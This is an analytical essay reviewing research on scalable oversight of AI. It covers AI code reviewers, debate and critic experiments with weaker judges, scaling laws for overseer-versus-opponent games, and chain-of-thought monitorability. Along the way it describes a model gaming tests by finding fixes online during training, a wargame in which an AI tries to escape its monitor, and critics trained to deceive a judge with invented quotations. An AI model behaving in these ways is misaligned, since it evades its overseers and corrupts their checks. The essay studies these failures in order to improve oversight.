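Shen and colleagues count about one in six of the Django patches that pass the benchmark as wrong. If such a reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the sound ones, the share of wrong patches would fall from 17% of those submitted to 9% of those accepted. Cutting the share roughly in half is useful for everyday work but inadequate where one bad patch could be disastrous.

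Of the 55 patches counted as wrong, 32 may not be, because the stricter test may demand something that the problem description never asked for. Without those 32, the benefit of high effort is no longer statistically supported for any model. All the patches had already passed one set of tests, which removed the obvious mistakes, so a reviewer would miss fewer flaws in ordinary code. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI to review every change, so the finding that no setting makes a strong gate against wrong patches runs against their commercial interest.

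### The Verification Horizon

Passing weak tests becomes a bigger problem once developers train on the results. In *The Verification Horizon*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team argue that, for coding agents, reliably checking a solution is now harder than writing a plausible one, a reversal of the usual pattern. Tests, scoring guides and AI judges only approximate what a user wants, and training pushes the model towards behaviour that they wrongly reward. The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as the model improves, so developers must keep rebuilding the checks.

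Their clearest evidence comes from training a Qwen model to repair software, with a reward for passing the tests. Some of its attempts took shortcuts, such as finding the original repair online. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved a solution this way, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts, so training rewarded the habit. By the end of training, the model passed an average of 28.6% of the tasks on three benchmarks using a shortcut and 40.2% without one. Late in training, the pass rate could stay high while honest solutions became much rarer.

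The Qwen team then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and penalises known shortcuts. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer searched recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. With the monitor, passes by shortcut fell to 0.6% and legitimate passes rose to 60.5%.

This is strong evidence that a fixed set of tests fails under training, but weaker evidence that updating the checks solves the problem. The same monitor penalised shortcuts during training and classified passes as honest afterwards, so a trick missing from its list would have counted as an honest pass. The rise in honest passes is harder to dismiss, because the total pass rate fell by much less than the shortcuts did, but some of that rise could come from unrecognised tricks.

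The paper also tests AI evaluators on whole software projects that several models wrote from a description. The evaluator inspected up to four versions of each project and had to give the highest score to the version that did best on the original project's tests. Qwen 3.6 Plus succeeded 62.6% of the time, and its successor, Qwen 3.7 Plus, succeeded 67.3% of the time.

Better instructions made more difference than the newer model. An early prompt produced a success rate of 57.9%. Evaluators often graded code without running it, repaired bugs before grading, or made excuses for the code's writer when a test failed. Forbidding such behaviour helped raise the rate to 67.4%, but a still more detailed prompt lowered it to 59.6%. A critic's measured ability therefore depends heavily on how people use it, and comparing generations requires instructions suited to each model.

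The difference between Qwen 3.6 and 3.7 is also too small to establish a trend, because the newer model's results varied by about 10 points between runs. The newer model did slightly worse when the evaluators had to pick out good projects rather than rank versions of the same one. *The Verification Horizon* never compares how well a model writes code with how well the same model checks it, so it argues for the reversal without measuring it. No person used the evaluators' findings to reach a verdict, so the paper also doesn't measure how much AI assistance helps people.

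### Better reviewers of the same code

AI reviewers have clearly improved between generations. Larger models in the CriticGPT experiment missed fewer planted bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex had higher precision and recall than GPT-5, and Qwen 3.7 Plus usually ranked projects better than Qwen 3.6 Plus. In each comparison, though, the code under review stayed the same while the reviewer changed.

Advocates and sceptics both expect newer AI reviewers to find more bugs in the same programs, but they disagree about what happens when the AI writing the programs improves too. A new reviewer might find 80% of the bugs in last year's programs, where its predecessor found 60%, but only 50% of those in programs by this year's model. Detecting this would require testing each generation of reviewer on code from the same generation of writer, with bugs confirmed by other means. OpenAI's comparison of human-written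 and Codex-written code varies the writer, but only within one generation and only for bugs that an earlier reviewer had found.

The field studies can't supply the missing trend, even with hundreds of thousands of comments. Zhong and colleagues point out that GitHub's review comments don't include the version of the agent that wrote them. A product may have switched models several times under the same account name.

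Comparisons with unaided people are also getting harder. In leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code had grown while people wrote fewer review comments per line, with far lower rates for automated accounts. People may be leaving routine remarks to AI reviewers and focusing on what matters, or they may be reading less. Comment counts can't distinguish the two, but in both cases fewer reviews show what people would have found by themselves.

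## How quickly overseers and overseen models improve

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the ability of both the overseer and the overseen, which the code-review comparisons did not. They had 14 language models play four games in which an overseer, a model in the evaluator's place, tries to stop an opponent instructed to get past it. Almost every model played both roles against all the others, so overseers faced both weaker and stronger opponents. The overseer has no assistant, though in the debate game it hears arguments from both sides. The results therefore concern the capability gap more than the assistance benefit.

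### From general ability to skill at a game

Engels and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They chose the ratings that best fitted the results under the standard formula from chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half its games, and one rated 400 points lower wins one in eleven, or about 9%. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how AI agents use extra computation, suggests a way to picture that gap. Suppose two equally skilled sides each submit their best attempt at a task, but one side gets ten attempts and the other gets one. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten attempts wins ten times in eleven, which is exactly a 400-point lead.

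The next step was to relate skill at a game to general ability, g. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by a model's Elo on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They propose a line with a plateau at each end:

- if g is at most g₁, the game rating stays at its lower plateau
- if g is between g₁ and g₂, the game rating is the lower plateau + α × (g − g₁)
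- if g is at least g₂, the game rating stays at its upper plateau

Below g₁, a player is too weak for small improvements to matter, and above g₂, it has nothing left to learn. Between the two, the slope α is how many points a player gains in the game for each point of general ability. If α is 0.5, a player that gains 100 points in general ability gains 50 in the game.

They first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns raising a running count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1, then 6, 11 and 16. The language models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the predicted shape, staying flat among the weakest models, then rising, then flattening again once models had found the winning strategy.

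### Slopes in four oversight games

In Mafia, the overseers are five villagers who try to identify one hidden opponent through discussion and votes, while the opponent eliminates a villager each night. In debate, two debaters defend different answers to a question for three rounds, and the overseer picks a side without seeing the source text. In code inspection, the overseer tries to recognise a program that the opponent has altered to give a wrong result on one particular input. In the wargame, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and the overseer plays the monitor, while a third model narrates and decides whether the AI escapes.

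The last column of the table gives the estimated success rate of oversight with the best number of intermediate stages, against an opponent 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
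| Code inspection | Rises slightly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate gave the most favourable slopes. Better models were better judges, but they were no more successful as debaters at getting the wrong answer accepted. Engels and colleagues expected this, because both debaters count as the opponent, so a stronger opponent also argues better for the right answer. The pattern held on three of the four sets of questions, and on the fourth both ratings were mostly flat. Each set had only 20 questions, so the measured accuracy of a judge who is right about half the time would have a standard error of 11 percentage points in any single pairing.

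In code inspection, by contrast, opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did. This was because an opponent also lost if its altered program failed the ordinary tests or didn't misbehave as intended, and stronger models made these mistakes less often. Among the alterations that worked, those by stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer. The share of working alterations that overseers missed is the closest measure in this game to a missed-flaw rate, so the opponents' larger gain is not clear evidence of the stalling that sceptics predict.

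The opponents' gains from making fewer mistakes must also stop once nearly all their alterations work. Extending the early results in a straight line would then overstate how dangerous later models are at this game. But the game, as Engels and colleagues describe it, has no penalty for false alarms, so an overseer could improve its rating just by calling more programs suspicious.

The success rates are also hard to compare across games, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other three games. The 51.7% for debate is barely better than guessing, and much of its large lead over the other rates comes from the rules.

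### Overseeing in stages

Engels and colleagues also study nested scalable oversight, a scheme much like recursive reward modeling. A trusted overseer oversees a somewhat stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' chances of success to get the overall chance.

Suppose both slopes are 1, so each point of general ability adds one point of game skill in either role. Suppose also that an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability are equally good at the game. If the final opponent is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, overseeing it in a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises the chance of success for each step to 24%, but both steps succeed only 6% of the time.

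Now suppose the game favours overseers enough that the first overseer matches the final opponent in game skill despite being 400 points behind in general ability. Oversight in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the overseer has a 200-point lead in game skill at each step and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time.

| Overseer's head start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
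|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% | 52% |

Overseeing in small steps helps only when the overseer has enough of an advantage to win most of them. Even then, too many steps reduce the chance of success, because each one can fail. In Engels and colleagues' analysis, the best step size approaches 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, when the slopes are equal and the head start is very large.

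Splitting oversight into steps also doesn't stop the success rate from falling as the gap widens. With the same 400-point head start and a gap of 800 points, the best plan has four steps and succeeds 33% of the time, compared with 9% for a single step and 58% at half the gap. Each additional 400 points of gap multiplies the chance of success by about 0.58. Equal slopes are therefore not enough for oversight to scale. Later steps have to become easier, which requires the overseer's slope to be steeper than the opponent's.

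This seems to contradict Engels and colleagues' finding that widening the gap in general ability makes staged oversight easier. But they hold the gap in game skill fixed. A more intelligent opponent with the same game skill must be worse at the game relative to its intelligence, which amounts to giving the overseer a larger head start.

### What a slope says about a fixed overseer

The same straight lines show why a comparison of slopes can mislead when the overseer is a person. Let h be the overseer's head start, x the amount by which the overseer's general ability has since grown, and d the gap in general ability. With slopes m_G for the overseer and m_H for the opponent, the overseer's lead in game skill is

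h + (m_G − m_H) × x − m_H × d

If the overseers are models that improve along with their opponents, d stays the same while x grows, and the side with the steeper slope eventually leads. A person's ability stays roughly fixed, so x is zero and the lead shrinks by m_H for every point the opponent gains, whatever the overseer's slope. In Mafia, for example, the overseer's slope is steeper, so overseers gain an advantage as both sides improve, but a fixed overseer's lead still shrinks because the opponent's slope is also positive.

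By this measure, debate is promising for human judges mainly because the debaters' rating stayed flat, and only secondarily because better models judged better. However, every debater got the same questions. More capable models will work on harder questions, and a flat slope on a fixed set doesn't show that a judge could follow debates about those. The flat slope also means that judges gained nothing from stronger debaters, whereas advocates of assisted oversight hope that better help will produce better verdicts.

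The starting gap between overseers and opponents matters as much as how quickly each side improves. In both debate and the wargame, overseers improve while opponents stay mostly flat, yet the estimated success rates are 51.7% for debate and 9.4% for the wargame. Overseers that improve faster can still take a long time to make up for a bad starting position. The estimates also assume that neither side reaches its upper plateau. If overseers reach theirs first, opponents can overtake them even in a game where overseers used to improve faster.

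Engels and colleagues recommend that designers of oversight methods look for tasks that favour the overseer when both sides are equally able, and where performance rises steeply with ability for the overseer but slowly for the opponent. When the overseer's skill is fixed, the advantage at equal ability and the opponent's rate of improvement matter most.

### Leaderboard ratings as a measure of intelligence

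Chatbot Arena ratings measure which answers people prefer. People usually prefer answers from more capable models, but a model can also win votes with a pleasant style. Engels and colleagues suspect this explains some of the irregular results among the weaker models in the counting game. It also makes the ratings an awkward measure for a study of oversight, because answers that please people without being better are among the things overseers need to watch for.

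A single rating also doesn't show how a model's performance differs between tasks. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models on social games, then recalculated the ratings for each type of game. On one type, Gemma3-4B came second and the larger Gemma3-12B came last, 166 Elo points behind. The overall ranking mostly reflected games with hidden roles. If a general rating can be this inaccurate for a particular task, a 400-point gap on a leaderboard might correspond to a much larger or smaller gap on the work someone wants to oversee.

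The narrow range of models is a more serious limit. Their Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a span of 274 points, so every estimate for a 400-point gap extends the lines beyond any pairing that was played. In code inspection, even the strongest opponents did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate for overseers depends on the trend continuing past that point. The researchers' own summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts success near zero for gaps beyond about 1,000 points, an estimate that depends even more on the trend continuing. The strongest model in the study was a version of GPT-4o, and none was a reasoning model, so the slopes may be quite different for systems in late 2026.

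### Whether the steps are independent

Multiplying the chances of success assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could compound errors or reduce them. If the two steps that each have a 76% chance of success always succeeded or failed together, the chance of passing both would be 76%, not 58%, so dependence doesn't by itself make the calculation too optimistic.

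It can, however, make failures much harder to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods may make the same mistakes, as may studies that rely on the same assumptions. Ten assessments that all overlook the same problem can therefore look like ten independent confirmations. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people could become confident in a dangerous system even if every result were correct and no agent had tried to deceive them.

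*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that models' mistakes increasingly overlap. This would also lower the chance of success within each step, and the lines fitted to weaker and more varied models might not show the effect.

An overseer's win also doesn't show that the losing model can be trusted. In code inspection, the overseer wins by catching its opponent tampering with a program, but a model caught tampering is hardly ready to oversee the next model. For staged oversight to work, developers would have to turn each detected failure into training that makes the model trustworthy, a step none of the four games tests.

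### Games as substitutes for oversight

A game's rules can create much of one side's advantage over the other. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports a small pilot of a hidden-role game with the same model on both sides. Two impostors won all five matches against four crewmates, four out of five against five crewmates, and two out of five against six. Taken at face value, adding the sixth crewmate shifts the odds by about 310 Elo points, without any change in intelligence. Five matches per setting are far too few for a reliable figure, but the results suggest that much could depend on an arbitrary choice such as the number of players. Engels and colleagues tested only one arrangement of Mafia and say that others might scale differently.

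Whether deception or detection improves faster may differ even between similar games. In *Hoodwinked* (2023), an earlier text game in which players try to identify a killer among them, more advanced models seemed to do better mainly because they were better at deceiving the others during discussion. But in Mafia, models gained more as detectors than as deceivers. The two studies used different models and rules, so neither result settles which skill grows faster.

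The wargame results also depended on the narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether the AI had escaped. A clever plan therefore helped only if the narrator identified it as clever. This limit could explain the flat slope for opponents, as could the fact that the models played their roles on request. A model trained to defeat oversight might behave very differently, but Engels and colleagues couldn't test this across all their models because many were proprietary.

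They compare their aim to the standards for other dangerous technologies, such as a limit of one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft, and propose repeating the calculation in more realistic settings, including RLHF. That would be worthwhile, since few other studies even try to estimate the chance that oversight fails. But the 10% estimate depends so heavily on rules, ratings and extrapolation that it is much less reliable than an engineering failure rate. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the balance between overseer and opponent varies by task than it does for any particular number.

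### Monitoring newer models

AI companies already use one model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. Being able to read this reasoning gives a monitor an advantage, but recent findings suggest that this advantage is shrinking. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over the content of their written reasoning.

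By November the outlook for monitoring was worse. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing its steps down, while later training can increase its control over what it does write. They expect monitoring models through their written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) described results from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They reported that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

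Engels and colleagues fit straight lines that treat the overseer's head start as fixed for a given task. If part of that head start comes from reasoning that newer models no longer need to write down, estimates based on older models will be too optimistic wherever monitors rely on that reasoning. Developers may be able to recover some of the lost monitorability through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. Other training had made the reasoning of the paper's three test models less revealing, and the extra stage made all three easier to monitor.

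## Weak model judges helped by stronger critics

Many tests of assisted oversight replace the human evaluator with a weaker AI model, usually called the judge, partly because model judgments cost less. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about five million model calls for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, far more judgments than anyone could afford to buy from people. Researchers can also set the capability gap by choosing a stronger or weaker judge, and test that judge on questions with known answers. However, a small model may not fail in the same ways as a person.

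### Hidden evidence and visible evidence

The most encouraging early result came from judges who lacked information rather than skill. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. The judges got help from either a debate between two copies of a model that had the story, or a consultancy, in which one copy argued for a single answer that was wrong half the time. A tool marked the quotations that really appeared in the story, so the judges knew which ones they could trust.

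| Help given | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser (consultancy) | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made it less accurate. But a model judge that could read the story scored 92.5% unaided, so the debaters mostly supplied evidence that the judge could understand, rather than helping with a task beyond its ability. Khan and colleagues also warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

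Kenton and colleagues tested judges that had the same information as the debaters, on questions in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models were tested as judges. The weakest, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate than when it answered the questions directly. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse. Because only one of the four judges improved, and only modestly, these results are weak support for debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest this may be partly because developers train models far more to answer questions than to judge arguments.

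They found a clearer benefit from adding an opponent when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. When that model argued alone, judges were about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. With an opponent, judges rejected many more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything, but they didn't force any model to defend an answer it thought was wrong. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the judge also sees one-sided advice, in which the proposer defends its solution with no critic present.

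The code task had 976 programming contest problems, with hidden tests as ground truth. The logic task had 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and produce the next grid exactly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone by proposer / judge | Change in macro-F1 from debate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
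| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Macro-F1 gives the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" equal weight, even though most solutions are correct. For the larger Qwen pair, the F1 score for "incorrect" rose by almost 24 points and the score for "correct" by about 4, so macro-F1 rose by 14. Plain accuracy rose by about half as much, from 80.5% to 87.9%. Most of the improvement came from judges no longer approving wrong solutions.

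One-sided advice is a low bar, however, because hearing only from the proposer can make a judge more inclined to agree. Elasky and colleagues also tested judges that saw only the solution, and their counts give roughly these rates:

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted, alone → with debate | Correct solutions rejected, alone → with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64% → 33% | 6% → 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 22% | 17% → 0% |
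| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40% → 47% | 35% → 1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 40% → 42% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% → 43% | 21% → 12% |

Only the first two judges accepted fewer wrong solutions with debate than alone, and for Gemini the difference was 6 solutions out of 45. Opus 4.5 improved because it nearly stopped rejecting correct solutions, a third of which it had rejected when judging alone. With debate, it accepted 22 of the 47 wrong solutions instead of 19. An overseer worried about rare, serious flaws would gain little from fewer rejections of correct solutions. Qwen3-4B became more likely to approve both correct and wrong solutions. Even the judges that benefited most missed between a fifth and a half of the wrong solutions.

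### Checking a critique or repeating it

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic has a "usable advantage", meaning that it is better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone. This difference, the critic-judge gap, was clearly positive for the three pairs that gained. It was slightly negative for gpt-oss and less than one point for the smaller Qwen pair.

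The judge must also check what the critic claims. In one contest problem, the task was to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program ruled out totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, worked through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the higher minimum, the judge rederived it, made up a three-node case that neither the proposer nor the critic had mentioned, and found that the program failed on it.

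In another problem, the critic correctly objected that the program gave the wrong output when n was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection by citing a special rule for zero that the program didn't have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

When the judges that benefited from debate reached a correct verdict, they had done some checking of their own in 91–100% of cases. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure fell from 82% with one-sided advice to 31% with debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. Having a critic seems to have made these two judges do their own checking less often. A single AI reviewer, Claude Opus, produced these figures by labelling the judges' explanations, and nobody compared its labels with a person's. The 51-point drop for gpt-oss-20B is unlikely to be just labelling error, but smaller differences could be.

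Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. For the three pairs that gained, judges given only the solution and one critique agreed with judges given the full debate in 94–99% of cases. A single critique cost about a third as much as a full debate for the larger Qwen pair and half as much for Opus. When a second proposer defending its own solution replaced the critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did no better than with one proposer, and the Qwen3-4B judge did worse.

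Elasky and colleagues call their condition a hypothesis rather than an established law because they tested only five pairs. Neither part of the condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment didn't test whether a diligent judge would gain from a critic no better than itself, or whether a lazy judge would gain from a much better one. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and the logic puzzles appeared only among them. The two null results don't rule out a small benefit, since the experiment could easily have missed anything below 3 to 5 points.

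Human overseers should find it easier over time to get help from critics stronger than themselves, because critics improve and people don't. The worry is that people may not be able to check those critics' claims, because checking also takes skill.

### Changing the size of the gap

Elasky and colleagues also varied the gap between debaters and judge directly for one pair, keeping the Qwen3.5-122B debates but replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model itself. Debate's lead over one-sided advice shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, almost entirely because the stronger judge needed less help. This is good news for assisted oversight, because both judges reached a macro-F1 of about 0.83 with debate, even though the 35B judge scored only 0.66 unaided and the 122B judge scored 0.80.

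But both judges saw the same solutions, whereas a stronger policy would also have made mistakes that were harder to find. And a judge can be too weak to benefit, as Qwen3-4B probably was.

Some of debate's lead came from the judge's instructions rather than from ability. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to verify the solution by working through an example, which sometimes led it to invent bugs in correct programs. With simpler instructions, the 35B judge did better on one-sided advice, and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points. When the stronger judge also had the simpler instructions, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. But gpt-oss-20B did worse with the simpler instructions, so neither set was fair to every judge.

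Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems against the verdicts of a weaker judge. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts deteriorated faster during training than the normal judge's, with or without a critic. Letting the proposer answer the critic made up for much of this, and the trained model was nearly as accurate as with the normal judge and a single critique.

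With the normal judge, the extra reply did not help, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding about rebuttals. A weak judge may need the reply because it can't detect a critic's dishonesty by itself. The critics in this experiment learned to mislead the weakened judge with made-up quotations and false claims that the proposer had misread the problem.

These results and the 2024 ones suggest that critics help most when the judge is moderately weaker than the critic. A judge nearly as good as the critic has little to learn from it, and a much weaker judge can't follow or test its arguments. This pattern would be discouraging for oversight, since the gap between people and AI is expected to keep growing. So far the evidence comes from a few judges at each end of the range, and no experiment has varied the gap in small steps while holding everything else fixed.

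### When the critic is the weaker model

A critic can be of some use even if it is weaker than the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model comment on a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. The comments could be as vague as a suggestion to check a boundary case. With comments from Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved its single-attempt success rate from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows precise instructions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rate rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

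The experiment lacks an important comparison in which the larger model revises its answers without a critique. On IFEval, the second attempt may account for most of the gain. Given 16 attempts, the larger model met the instructions at least once in 77.8% of cases without revising and in 90.8% with ordinary critiques. When Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, wherever such critiques existed, the figure was still 88.0%. On the science questions, those bad critiques eliminated the gain, so the content of the critiques mattered there.

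Jin and colleagues then trained larger models to answer as they would if given a good critique. On held-out science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. On IFEval it rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. However, they selected good critiques by keeping only those that led to a correct revised answer. Recognising a correct answer requires ground truth, which a weak supervisor wouldn't have on a really hard task.

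The method addresses a different problem from the other experiments. The weak critic helps the strong model do better work but doesn't make anyone better at judging that work. A person could keep giving such hints long after losing the ability to check the results, provided the model sincerely tries to use them.

### From model judges to people

Two experiments gave the same debates, or debates of the same kind, to both people and models, and their results differ on whether model judges are a good guide to human ones. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, they were. The same kinds of help improved both groups' judgments, with the same ranking of which helped most, and the models scored lower throughout. If that held generally, results with model judges would be a cautious estimate of what people can do.

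Debate did not help weaker model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When they heard from a single adviser instead, their accuracy hardly changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

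The debates did not affect model judges consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

The 16-point gain in the human result is less impressive than it looks. Carro and colleagues recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, and the group initially scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the gain could be recovery from that unusually low start, and 57.6% is still a poor score for an overseer. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

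Still, the experiment shows a weakness in using models as stand-ins for people. Most of the model judges already knew the facts from their training data, and they were far more accurate before reading anything than people were after reading. Although they were weaker than the debater on general benchmarks, they were not weaker on these questions. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also explain why it worked so well for judges who couldn't read the story. If so, the type of gap matters as much as its size, and people should gain much more from critics that tell them things they can readily understand than from critics on questions where the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

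Model judges also have more in common with the models they judge than people do. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and policy had similar designs and training data, and that human oversight of superhuman AI might fail in quite different ways. One advantage of human judges is that their blind spots are less likely to match the policy's. People's mistakes may also differ more from one another. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, while panels of three or seven copies of one model did not gain significantly. However, model judges don't become less careful over many verdicts, as people do when they get tired or bored.

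The biggest difference between model judges and human judges is that people don't improve with each model release. Elasky and colleagues had Opus 4.6 critique for Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for Gemini 3 Flash. If someone repeats the experiment in a year with the latest models, the judges will again be slightly behind their critics, and the gain may again be about 14 points. That result would be little evidence about human judges, who would be a year further behind the critics.

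Experiments that keep the same judge and vary the debaters are closer to the situation of human overseers. Both 2024 studies did this and found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, though Kenton and colleagues found only a small effect. But in both studies, the main judge was the same model as the strongest debaters (Gemini 1.5 Pro in Kenton and colleagues' study), so the debaters at most matched the main judge's capability.

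Model judges stand in for people in these experiments, but they may end up doing the actual judging. Kenton and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that developers will use each generation of AI to judge the next. In that case the results for model judges apply directly, and the judge's ability rises with every release. Human overseers would then have to decide whether to trust the judge, which none of these experiments measured.

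## Training a model to win its evaluators' approval

Elasky and colleagues studied judges evaluating solutions, and OpenAI tested CriticGPT on code, but neither used output from a model trained to win the evaluator's approval. In RLHF, training keeps moving the policy towards whatever its evaluators reward, so a critic that catches most flaws at the start may catch far fewer by the end, even if the critic itself has not become worse.

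### One round of selection

Suppose 50% of a policy's outputs are sound, 40% have a plain flaw and 10% have a subtle one. Evaluators with an assistant catch 95% of the plain flaws and 40% of the subtle ones, and never reject sound work. In 100 outputs they catch 38 plain flaws and 4 subtle ones, or 84% of the 50 flaws.

Now train the policy to produce only the kinds of output that the evaluators accepted. They accepted 58: 50 sound, 2 plainly flawed and 6 subtly flawed. Flawed outputs therefore fall from 50% to 8 in 58, or 14%. But three quarters of the remaining flaws are subtle, so the same evaluators with the same assistant now detect

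0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 40% = 54%

Repeating the selection continues the trend:

| | Before training | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 50% | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| Subtly flawed outputs | 10% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Missed-flaw rate with help | 16% | 46% | 59% | 60% |
| Undetected flaws per output | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

For everyday work, this training succeeds because fewer flaws go undetected. The share of flaws that evaluators miss rises only because the easy-to-spot flaws disappear first, and it levels off at 60%, the share of subtle flaws they miss.

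Real training can go worse than this for two reasons. First, the policy can't produce a sound answer to some problems. If 80% of its answers to such problems are plainly flawed and 20% subtly flawed, one round of selection leaves 75% subtly flawed. Every answer is still wrong, but the share that evaluators accept rises from 16% to 46%. Second, reinforcement learning generates new variations as well as filtering existing outputs. If the policy finds a kind of flaw that evaluators almost never catch, the missed-flaw rate can climb well past 60%. If evaluators accept answers with that flaw more often than sound answers, the flawed answers will even displace sound ones.

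### Wrong answers that people approved

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to reject. They trained two models that were small for the time, with 7 billion parameters each. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and wrote arguments for its answers. The other wrote programs to solve contest problems.

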